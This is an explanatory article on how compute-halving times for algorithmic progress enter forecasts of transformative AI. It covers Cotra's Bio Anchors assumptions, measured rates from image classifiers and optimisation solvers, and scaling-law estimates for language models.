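# Compute-halving times for algorithmic progress in AI forecasts, and whether one rate can cover paradigm shifts

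## What a compute-halving time is and what it does in a forecast

A compute-halving time is the time it takes for better algorithms to halve the computation needed to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a given standard. With a halving time of one year, a result that needs 1,000 units of computation today will need 500 next year and 250 the year after. Forecasters use the figure to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumed a halving time of roughly 2 to 3 years. Later estimates range from about a year down to a few months. This disagreement could move a forecast by five years or by twenty, depending on the other quantities in the calculation, which is short enough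 to do by hand.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters, and they acquire their abilities through training. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's method, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. For example, a network guesses whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely next time. Each guess and each adjustment takes arithmetic, and a large model goes through an enormous number of both.

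Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast a chip works. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the approximation that a language model's training compute is about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text would need about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

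Numbers this large are easier to handle as powers of ten, and each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 10^23 FLOP. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. One H100 at full speed would therefore need a little over three years to train GPT-3. An order of magnitude corresponds to about 3.3 halvings, because 2^3.3 is about 10.

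Developers can make a training run cheaper by buying chips that perform more FLOP per dollar, or by finding a method that reaches the same result in fewer FLOP. Only the second is algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues call one algorithm twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. The gain may come from a new network architecture, a better procedure for adjusting the parameters, or more carefully chosen training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this with a training job that occupied 10,000 H100s in 2022. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same job would occupy only about 1,000 H100s in 2024.

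Forecasters often combine the two kinds of improvement into a single quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If algorithms are four times as efficient as they were in 2020, a run of 10^25 physical FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25 effective FLOP in 2020 terms, because a developer using 2020 methods would have needed that much to match it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) points out that halving the compute requirement every year is equivalent to doubling effective compute every year.

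*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two forms of algorithmic progress, a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability and a rise in the capability achievable with a fixed amount of compute. A halving time describes only the fall in compute. Predicting how much better next year's systems will be also requires a rule that links compute to capability.

### Converting between units

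Researchers report the same rate in several forms, so it is easy to compare their figures incorrectly. If h is the halving time in months, the yearly efficiency factor is 2^(12/h).

| Halving time | Yearly efficiency factor | Compute still needed after one year | Time to gain one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64× | 1.6% | about 7 months |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 35% | 2.2 years |
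| 12 months | 2× | 50% | 3.3 years |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 59% | 4.4 years |
| 2.5 years | 1.3× | 76% | 8.3 years |

A rate of 3× a year corresponds to a halving time of about 7.6 months. Some writers would express the same rate as growth of 200% a year, others as 0.48 orders of magnitude a year.

Small differences in the yearly factor compound. Over ten years, a halving time of 2.5 years yields four halvings, a 16-fold saving in compute. A halving time of 16 months yields a saving of about 180-fold, and one of eight months about 33,000-fold. A halving time of two months, sustained for the same decade, would cut the requirement by a factor of about 10^18, enough to reduce GPT-3's training to on the order of 100,000 operations. That is not credible, which is a reason to check how long a period any very short halving time was observed over.

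### From a halving time to a date

A compute-based forecast of Cotra's type, as Epoch AI explains in a visual guide to her report, asks how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and then when somebody will be able to afford that much. The halving time connects the two. It carries the requirement forward from the base year:

requirement in year t = requirement in the base year × 2^(−(t − base year)/h)

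Here h is in years. The requirement falls to a half after one halving time, when the exponent is −1, and to a quarter after two, when it is −2. On a chart whose vertical axis goes up in powers of ten, the formula is a downward-sloping straight line, and a smaller h makes it steeper.

While the compute required for training falls, the compute AI companies can afford grows, because computation gets cheaper and budgets get bigger. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compute per dollar improves by about 1.5× a year and investment grows by about 2.5×, which together increase affordable compute by about 3.75× a year. The forecast date is the year in which affordable compute meets the falling requirement, which Karnofsky describes as the year in which what AI companies can spend equals what the training costs.

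Some forecasters hold the compute requirement fixed and let effective compute rise. In an interactive model that Epoch AI published, transformative AI becomes achievable once algorithmic efficiency × investment × FLOP per dollar exceeds the requirement. This method predicts the same year as lowering the requirement, because dividing one side of an inequality by the efficiency gain is equivalent to multiplying the other side by it.

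With constant growth rates the date has a simple formula. Let G be the gap in the base year between what is required and what is affordable, in orders of magnitude, and let g be the yearly growth factor of physical compute. Then

years until the crossing = G / (log₁₀ g + 0.301/h)

The denominator is the total number of orders of magnitude that progress closes each year. Hardware and spending contribute log₁₀ g, and algorithms contribute 0.301/h, where 0.301 is log₁₀ 2.

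Aenough realistic example for a forecast made in 2020 is a compute gap of 11 orders of magnitude. GPT-3 had used about 10^23 FLOP, and one of Cotra's middle hypotheses centred on about 3 × 10^34, which a trillion H100s would take a year to perform. Physical compute in this example grows either 3.6× a year, which Astral Codex Ten reports from Epoch AI's figures, or 1.5× a year, roughly the rate if budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved.

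| Growth of physical compute | Halving time 2.5 years | Halving time 8 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× a year | about 16 years | about 11 years | about 5 years |
| 1.5× a year | about 37 years | about 17.5 years | about 20 years |

Changing the halving time from eight months to 2.5 years delays the date by five years in the top row and twenty in the bottom row. In the top row, physical compute supplies most of the 11 orders of magnitude under either halving time: nine if it is 2.5 years and six if it is eight months. In the bottom row, with the eight-month figure, algorithms supply almost eight and physical compute only three. The slower hardware and spending grow, the more the date depends on h. If physical compute stopped growing, the time needed to close the gap would be proportional to h, at 24 years for a halving time of eight months and 91 years for one of 2.5 years.

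A fast rate also makes uncertainty about the compute requirement matter less. Cotra's median estimates for the family of hypotheses she weighted most range from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long a task the model must learn to carry out. If physical compute grows 3.6× a year and algorithms halve the requirement every eight months, it takes seven years to cover those seven orders of magnitude. If physical compute grows 1.5× a year and the halving time is 2.5 years, it takes nearly 24.

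Published forecasts seldom use single numbers throughout. Epoch AI's interactive model draws the requirement, the rate of algorithmic progress and the other inputs at random from ranges of plausible values, then calculates when the budget reaches the requirement. It repeats this many times, and the share of runs in which the budget has reached the requirement by a given year is the probability for that year. This produces a range of dates, but each run still compares a requirement with a budget. The dates are also for when a developer could afford the computing power. The AI itself could arrive later because, as Karnofsky notes, a developer also needs researchers, experiments and a workable way to set up the trial and error.

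### What a single constant takes for granted

A forecaster who uses a single value for h assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate in every year, at every scale of compute, for every task, and at every level of research effort.

Constancy over time is the most visible of them because it makes the line straight. It cannot hold forever, because any task needs some minimum amount of computation. The bottom row of the example assumes eight-month halvings for 17.5 years. That is 26 halvings, or a saving of about 80 million-fold, and there may not be that much waste to remove. Epoch AI's interactive model therefore includes a limit on total algorithmic gains, and progress slows to zero as it nears the limit. Such a limit has little effect on a forecast that crosses early but a large effect on one that crosses late.

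Constancy across scale means that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small experiment as in the largest training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the size of the gain instead depends on the scale at which one measures it. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) asks whether one should count the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 results, or the compute that 2024 algorithms would save in matching 2020 results. The two answers agree if h is constant, but they can differ if savings vary with scale, and a forecaster studying runs far larger than any yet attempted then has to choose between them.

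The assumption about tasks is hard to avoid and hard to test. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, define algorithmic progress as the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach past capabilities. Researchers can measure this reduction because some system has already reached the capability in question. No system has yet reached the capabilities of a transformative model, so a forecaster has to borrow the rate from some other task, such as recognising images or predicting text, and guess how well it carries over. Epoch AI's interactive model makes the guess explicit by multiplying a rate from computer vision by a "domain transfer multiplier". Epoch AI took the multiplier's range of values from a poll of its own staff, so the resulting rate is partly a matter of opinion.

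Algorithmic progress also depends on how many people work on it and how many experiments they run, and both numbers change. *GATE* makes the growth of software efficiency depend on investment in research and on how much efficiency researchers have already gained. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the compute available for experiments as the only input that matters. If something like this is right, the assumptions in the bottom row of the example are inconsistent. If physical compute grew only 1.5× a year, researchers would have fewer chips to experiment on and would probably not keep halving the requirement every eight months, so the 17.5 years would be too short. In the opposite direction, AI systems that did part of the research could shorten h, which a fixed value also can't reflect. A forecast depends most on h when hardware and spending grow slowly,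 which is also when h is least likely to stay constant.

All four assumptions concern whether h varies, but a paradigm shift raises the question of whether any h describes what happened. A paradigm shift is a change in the kind of system or training, rather than a more efficient version of the existing kind. Genewein and colleagues draw a similar line. They count longer memory or continual learning, which large research communities already work on, as evolutions of the current paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes such as completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures.

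If a paradigm shift only reduces the compute needed for training, even by a large factor, it can still be expressed in halvings after the fact. A sudden hundredfold reduction equals 6.6 halvings, or nearly 17 years of progress at 2.5 years per halving, although the formula doesn't predict when such a jump will come. Halvings are harder to apply when a new method does something the old one could not do with any amount of compute that anyone could assemble. The old requirement is then astronomically large or does not exist, so there is no sensible ratio between the old and new requirements. Less dramatic innovations can raise a similar difficulty. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists training on human feedback among changes to language models that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

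## How the Bio Anchors forecast set its halving times

Cotra's report, usually known as Bio Anchors, estimates the compute requirement in six ways and gives each estimate its own halving time and a limit on total algorithmic progress. The halving times range from 2 to 3.5 years, longer than most that researchers had measured by 2020. Cotra chose them by judgement, and in her model the limits can matter more than the halving times.

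### The requirement with 2020 algorithms

Bio Anchors forecasts the year in which a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra quantified "transformative" as making economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

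Nobody had built a transformative model, so Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation one might need. Her central estimate for the brain was about 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. She counted this per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, according to Epoch AI, that amount of data is three or four words of text.

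Three of the six estimates, or anchors, then apply a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, about 10^16. P is the number of parameters. Cotra derived it from the networks of the time, which performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input, and she assumed 0.1 to 10 such passes per second. Her distribution for P centres on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. A model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points, where α is about 0.8, so ten times the parameters require about six times the data.

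H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that answers customer service calls has a short horizon, since people can usually judge a reply from the few sentences around it. A model that must learn a difficult new skill from scratch might have a horizon of months or years, because each attempt takes that long to judge. Cotra considered values from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the range into short horizons (up to 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes), medium (up to a million seconds, or 12 days) and long (up to a billion seconds, or 32 years). The requirement is proportional to H, so moving from one category to the next multiplies it by about 1,000.

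The other anchors use biology more directly:

| Anchor | What stands in for the cost of training | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-scale neural network with feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-scale model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
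| Medium horizon | A brain-scale neural network with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-scale neural network with feedback within months or years | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The evolution figure treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumes that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time. The lifetime figure includes a large upward correction. Without it, thirty-two years at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to only about 10^24 FLOP, a few times what GPT-3 used. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought such low figures implausible, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Such low figures would also have made it quite likely that a training run on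 the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, could already produce transformative AI.

### From the requirement to a probability

Cotra next lowered each requirement year by year to allow for better algorithms. She compared the results with a projection of what a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Her spreadsheet starts in 2025 with a $1 billion run and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so the largest affordable run that year is 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

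Each anchor is a probability distribution several orders of magnitude wide, and the table shows only the medians. The model combines the six distributions according to their weights. The probability for a given year is the share of the combined distribution that lies below the amount of compute a developer can afford that year. Epoch AI reports these probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

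### Six rates and six limits

For algorithmic progress, Cotra chose a halving time and a maximum total improvement for each anchor. The last two columns below are calculated from them. One gives the year the improvement would reach its maximum if the halvings continued at the chosen rate from 2020, and the other spreads the same halvings evenly over the 80 years to 2100.

| Anchor | Halving time | Room for improvement (orders of magnitude) | Median requirement in 2100 (FLOP) | Room used up at full speed | Average time per halving, 2020–2100 |
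|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | about 2 | 10^26 | 2043 | 12 years |
| Short horizon | 3 years | about 2 | 3 × 10^29 | 2040 | 12 to 16 years |
| Genome | 3 years | about 3 | 3 × 10^30 | 2050 | 8 years |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | about 3 | 3 × 10^31 | 2040 | 8 years |
| Long horizon | 2 years | about 4 | 10^34 | 2047 | 6 years |
| Evolution | 2 years | about 5 | 10^36 | 2053 | 5 years |

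The anchors that require more compute generally have faster algorithmic progress and more room for it, presumably because a very high requirement implies an inefficient method that can be improved more. Algorithmic progress therefore narrows the range of the anchors' medians from 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 to ten in 2100.

The last column gives average halving times, which include decades in which progress has almost stopped. Cotra's assumed rate is one halving every three years while there is still plenty of room for progress. By her rounded figures, the short-horizon requirement falls from about 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2100, a factor of 33. That is five halvings in 80 years, or an average of one every 16 years. Rounding probably inflates the 16. The medium-horizon median is 3 × 10^34 and its horizons are 1,000 times longer, which suggests a short-horizon median nearer 3 × 10^31.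 A fall of the full two orders of magnitude would then end at 3 × 10^29, after 6.6 halvings, or one every 12 years.

Suppose every requirement is at its median and every limit is a hard stop. For the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms stop improving in 2040, when the requirement is 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Spending reaches 1% of United States GDP, about $400 billion, in 2042, and a developer can afford the training run in about 2044. Without the limit on algorithms, the date would be 2042. The training run for the long-horizon anchor becomes affordable in about 2063 with that limit and 2054 without it.

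In the same calculation, shortening the halving time without changing the limit doesn't move the crossing date. With a halving every eight months, the medium-horizon anchor uses up its three orders of magnitude in under seven years. The requirement then stays at 3 × 10^31 FLOP, the level the slower rate would reach by 2040, and the crossing is still in 2044. Removing the limit as well moves the crossing to about 2033. If the curve flattened gradually, the halving time would still have some influence, because the slower rate would not yet have used up all the possible savings in the 2040s. Even so, anyone who puts a faster measured rate into this model also has to decide whether three orders of magnitude is still the right total. Evidence about recent speed doesn't settle that, although a measured saving larger than the limit would show that the limit was too low.

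### Why the rates are slower than the measurements

Cotra's main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months. Their paper also reported a 13-month halving time for software that solves a standard kind of optimisation problem. A third source was Katja Grace's 2013 study of six areas of computing. Cotra did not examine it in detail, because most of it predated the boom in neural networks and its results were hard to convert into compute. She relied instead on a summary by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, who thought the study was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

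She started with these figures and lengthened them because she thought they probably overstated progress towards a transformative model. The measured problems were narrow and had clear benchmarks, so large groups of researchers could work on them directly. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the company's account of the Hernandez and Brown results, likewise limits its conclusion to "AI tasks with high levels of recent investment". Nobody can yet work directly on the cost of training a transformative model, and some of the savings on image classifiers or language models may not carry over to such a model.

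A transformative model might also have to combine several abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, and progress on one may do little for the others. If each took a third of the compute, a method that halved the compute needed for vision alone would cut the total by only a sixth.

These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they have weak points. The argument from separate abilities is weaker when one invention helps with several of them. Cotra herself describes TabNine, a code-completion tool built on the transformer, a network architecture first developed for human language. The argument from research attention also fits poorly with her spending forecast. If companies come to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single general-purpose training run, they will have a strong reason to work directly on making such runs cheaper.

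The arguments also don't establish how large the adjustment should be. A halving time of two years is 1.5 times the measured 16 months, and one of 3.5 years is 2.6 times as long. Over 20 years, the measured rate would save 4.5 orders of magnitude of compute, the two-year rate 3, and the 3.5-year rate 1.7. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that she expected many readers to want different numbers, including some who would shorten the measured halving times. Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had given it less time than the 2020 requirement, the price of computation or spending.

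### Where breakthroughs enter the model

The halving times cover only part of what Cotra meant by algorithmic progress. She distinguished incremental progress, the steady improvement of architectures and learning algorithms, from "breakthrough" progress, which makes training a transformative model broadly feasible when it had been astronomically difficult or impossible.

The forecast accounts for breakthroughs through the 10% of probability it places outside the six anchors. The spreadsheet has one cell for the probability that the true requirement exceeds every anchor at the start of the forecast, and another for the same probability in 2100. If the second number is lower, the spreadsheet shifts the difference onto the anchors over the century. For example, a user who enters 10% and then 4% assumes a 6% chance that the requirement exceeds every anchor with the methods of 2025 but falls within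 the anchors' range by 2100.

This means breakthroughs can add at most ten percentage points to the forecast, and only to cover the possibility that the anchors were too optimistic. They cannot reduce the compute that any anchor requires. If researchers discovered a method in 2030 that trained a transformative model with 10^27 FLOP, Cotra's model could represent it only as very fast incremental progress, and the limits in the table would rule that out for five of the six anchors. The lifetime anchor's limit would allow the necessary tenfold reduction, but not by 2030, because ten years at 3.5 years per halving reduces compute only sevenfold.

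Cotra distinguishes breakthroughs from other progress by whether they make an infeasible task feasible. A paradigm shift that only reduced the compute needed for an already feasible task would therefore not count as a breakthrough. Her halving times would have to cover it, although they describe gradual change.

Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog Cold Takes that an algorithmic breakthrough could bring transformative AI much sooner than Bio Anchors forecasts, and that the forecast essentially does not model this possibility. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought the model understated the long-run probability of transformative AI, because by then the field would probably have found routes that did not depend on scaling up 2020 methods. She thought it overstated the near-term probability, since regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could cause delays. Epoch AI suggests reading the result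 as a "soft upper bound" on the date, because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI.

### What Cotra changed after publication

Each anchor in the 2020 model has a wide distribution for the compute requirement but a single value for the halving time. Readers could compare Cotra's best guess with a conservative and an aggressive version of the spreadsheet, but none of these versions included uncertainty about the rate. When a reader raised this after publication, Cotra agreed that a proper model would include "pretty wide" uncertainty about algorithmic progress. She ranked this among the most important improvements, alongside better estimates of horizon length and model size.

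The omission matters more for later dates, because an error in the rate accumulates. Between 2020 and 2040, a one-year halving time would produce 15 more halvings than a four-year one, a difference of 4.5 orders of magnitude if progress reached no limit. For comparison, Cotra aimed for an uncertainty of roughly five orders of magnitude in either direction in the compute requirement. Including uncertainty about the halving time would make both early and late dates more probable.

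In August 2022 Cotra published an update to her personal forecast. Her median moved from about 2050 to 2040, and her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. The first reason she listed was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought a model that automated most AI research might be enough, because it would speed up everything else. Such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so she gave more weight to short horizons. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. At the rates in her model, before any of the limits apply, that correction alone moves the forecast a little over two years earlier. She did not list a revised halving time among her reasons.

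One of Cotra's smaller adjustments, towards later dates, shows how awkwardly algorithmic discoveries can fit into her framework. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, which showed that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little data. This was algorithmic progress by the usual definition, because it let developers get better results from the same compute. But Cotra had fixed the size of a transformative model by analogy with the brain and then asked how much data a model of that size would need. The new result implied more data for a given size, so her estimate of the compute required went up. One reader objected that a better method can only reduce the compute needed to reach a goal, since developers can still use the old one. The objection holds for a fixed level of performance, but not for the goal in Cotra's formula,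 which is a brain-sized model trained in the most efficient proportions.

She described her 2020 projections of algorithms, hardware prices and spending as simple trendlines that she "didn't put very much thought into". She wrote that a better model would start from how much people invest in research and how much progress that investment produces. Profitable AI products would probably attract more research funding than the historical trend implied, and AI systems that are not yet transformative might take over some of the research. Both effects would make algorithms improve faster than she had assumed, by an amount that depends on the rest of the forecast.

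## Rates measured on fixed tasks and on published models

Until about 2025, forecasters took their halving times mostly from two kinds of study. In one, researchers pick an old result, train models with newer methods until they match it, and count the operations each method needs. In the other, they collect the published results of hundreds of models and estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu introduced the second approach in 2022, two years after Cotra's report.

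### Retraining image classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet as their baseline because its success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Their target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This means that the right label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures. They trained later networks from scratch, mostly with publicly available code and its suggested settings, and counted the compute each network used until it matched AlexNet. They calculated this compute by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes through the collection. The table lists the networks that set a new record for efficiency, with dates from OpenAI.

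| Network | Date | Passes needed | Billion operations per picture | Saving relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations each, or 69 billion operations per picture. EfficientNet took four passes at 0.39 billion, or 1.6 billion per picture, which is 44 times fewer. That reduction over seven years gives the 16-month halving time from which Cotra started. Over the same period, hardware that doubled every two years, as in the original Moore's law, would have improved 11-fold.

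The 16-month figure counts only networks that reached AlexNet's accuracy with less compute than any earlier network. It excludes VGG-11, which came after AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach the same accuracy, although it went on to a higher one. Researchers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown did little to tune their networks for this earlier, lower target, so better tuning could only have increased the measured compute savings.

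The 44-fold saving is sensitive to small choices in the set-up. A smoother learning-rate schedule often improved a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through the training data and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28. If its training had stopped at 62 passes, the saving would have been 30-fold. The halving time changes less than the total saving because it depends on the logarithm of that saving. A 30-fold saving over seven years is a halving every 17 months, and doubling or halving the 44-fold figure would give a halving time of 13 or 19 months.

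The halving time depends more on the task than on the accuracy target. For the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months, close to the AlexNet figure. On English-to-French translation, the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system, a halving every six months. They also found an eightfold reduction in compute in about a year for the board game Go and a fivefold reduction in two months for the video game Dota 2. The Go and Dota 2 gains each came largely from a single research group improving its own system, and Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing progress over such short periods with that of a whole field.

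### Longer records from optimisation software

Seven years is a short record for projecting several decades ahead. Older branches of computing have longer records, though these track the time a program takes to solve a problem, not the compute needed to train a model. One such branch is integer programming, the search for the best plan under constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Hernandez and Brown plotted the performance of successive commercial solvers on 1,892 such problems, with the hardware held fixed. Speed doubled every 13 months for about 20 years, a total gain of roughly 500,000-fold.

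Hernandez and Brown took the data from Robert Bixby, who had an incentive to show large gains because he designed the benchmark and ran the company behind Gurobi, one of the solvers. However, he stopped every run at 30,000 seconds, which made the old solvers look better than they were and so understated the gains. Hernandez and Brown also knew of no related field with faster measured progress over the period.

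*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) also put integer programming at roughly a doubling a year, but found much slower progress elsewhere. In competitions for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, performance rose by only 5–15% a year, a doubling every 5 to 14 years. Across the six areas, the contribution from algorithms ranged from half that of hardware to about the same. Grace advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic, since people notice and report the problems on which progress is fast. For example, retrospective surveys of the logic programs, which chose their problems after the fact, showed significantly faster progress than the competitions did.

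Rates also change within a single field. In linear programming, a simpler relative of integer programming that doesn't require whole numbers, the basic methods stayed much the same from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) recalls a general feeling that the main algorithm, after nearly 40 years of development, was unlikely to improve much further. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a different algorithm, which also revived interest in the old one. Between 1988 and 2004 the best available method became about 3,300 times faster on a given machine, which means that solution time halved every 16 months.

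Progress then slowed. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares solvers from both ends of that period on the same modern computer. Algorithms had made linear programming about nine times faster and integer programming about 50 times faster, or one halving every six years and every three and a half years, respectively. The comparison with Bixby's results is rough because the test problems differ, but Grace also reports, from one of Bixby's lectures, that one type of linear programming improved little between 2004 and 2011. Extending the 16-month rate for another 16 years would have predicted a gain of about 4,000-fold, while extrapolating from the slow years before 1985 would have missed almost all of the earlier gain.

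### What an old target leaves out

A measured rate of progress depends on how hard the problems were for the old method. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of the 1997 and 2002 versions of the solver CPLEX. The newer version was about 12 times faster on average, but 528 times faster on problems that had taken the older one more than 27 hours. The halving time over those five years was therefore 17 months on average, but less than seven months on the hard problems. Part of the difference is due to selection, because problems were counted as hard if the old solver happened to be slow on them. Still, Grace also found faster progress on harder problems in other data, which gives some support to Cotra's decision to assume faster progress for most of the anchors that need more compute.

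In the extreme case, the old method cannot reach the target at all. The 50-fold figure for integer programming leaves out many such problems. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, 62% of the problems on a recent benchmark went from needing more than 24 hours to taking 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues kept these separate because including them would let a researcher obtain any speed-up by adding more problems that the old solvers fail on and allowing more time. In the typical life cycle they describe, a problem almost always becomes solvable because of better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both contribute until the problem becomes easy, after which most further gains come from hardware.

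The enormous linear program zib03 went through the first part of this cycle quickly. No solver could handle it when researchers made it public in 2008, but one solved it in 139 days in 2009, and Koch and colleagues describe that first year's progress as infinite. About ten years later the time was down to 16.5 hours, a 200-fold gain that came from better software and better machines together.

The AlexNet series has a similar gap at its start, because it begins with AlexNet's accuracy and so excludes the work of first reaching it. Grace's report quotes an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun about the 2012 contest that AlexNet won, in which its team had an error rate of 15% "when everyone else gets 25%". Hernandez and Brown thought AlexNet had greatly reduced the compute needed for that level of accuracy, but did not estimate by how much. As another example, they guessed that matching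 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by scaling up an earlier game-playing method could easily have taken at least 1,000 times the compute.

They concluded that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterwards, and that the 44-fold figure may badly understate progress on image classification. This weighs against Cotra's reasons for lengthening the measured halving times. The size of the effect is a guess, but it applies to the years before anyone first trains a transformative model, which matter most for her forecast.

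Measuring progress against a fixed target also leaves out the resources used to find the new method. EfficientNet came from an automated search through possible architectures, and the 44-fold saving counts only the final training run. Other innovations save resources during development, for instance by making training succeed with a wider range of settings, and the measurement omits those savings too.

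### Fitting a scaling law to published models

A regression on published results can use every model, whatever its performance, so there is no need to pick a target level. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the choice of target can change the estimated pace about tenfold. Algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because an early model with somewhat more compute could have reached it, but they appear to explain almost all of the improvement if the target is hard.

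Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models. They started from the scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which predicts a model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow, and A and B set their size.

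To bring in algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially with the year of publication Y:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year. If b is 0.35, for example, a model published two years after the reference year gets as much out of its text as a reference-year model would get out of twice as much. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b, and

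halving time in years = ln 2 / (a + b)

If effective parameters doubled every 12 months and effective data every 24, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every eight months.

Ho and colleagues collected scores for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, using about 200 papers and their own evaluations of 25 models. The scores were on three text datasets, Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia. About 231 models had all the necessary information, and their training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more, because many similar models from one paper would make the result look more certain than it was.

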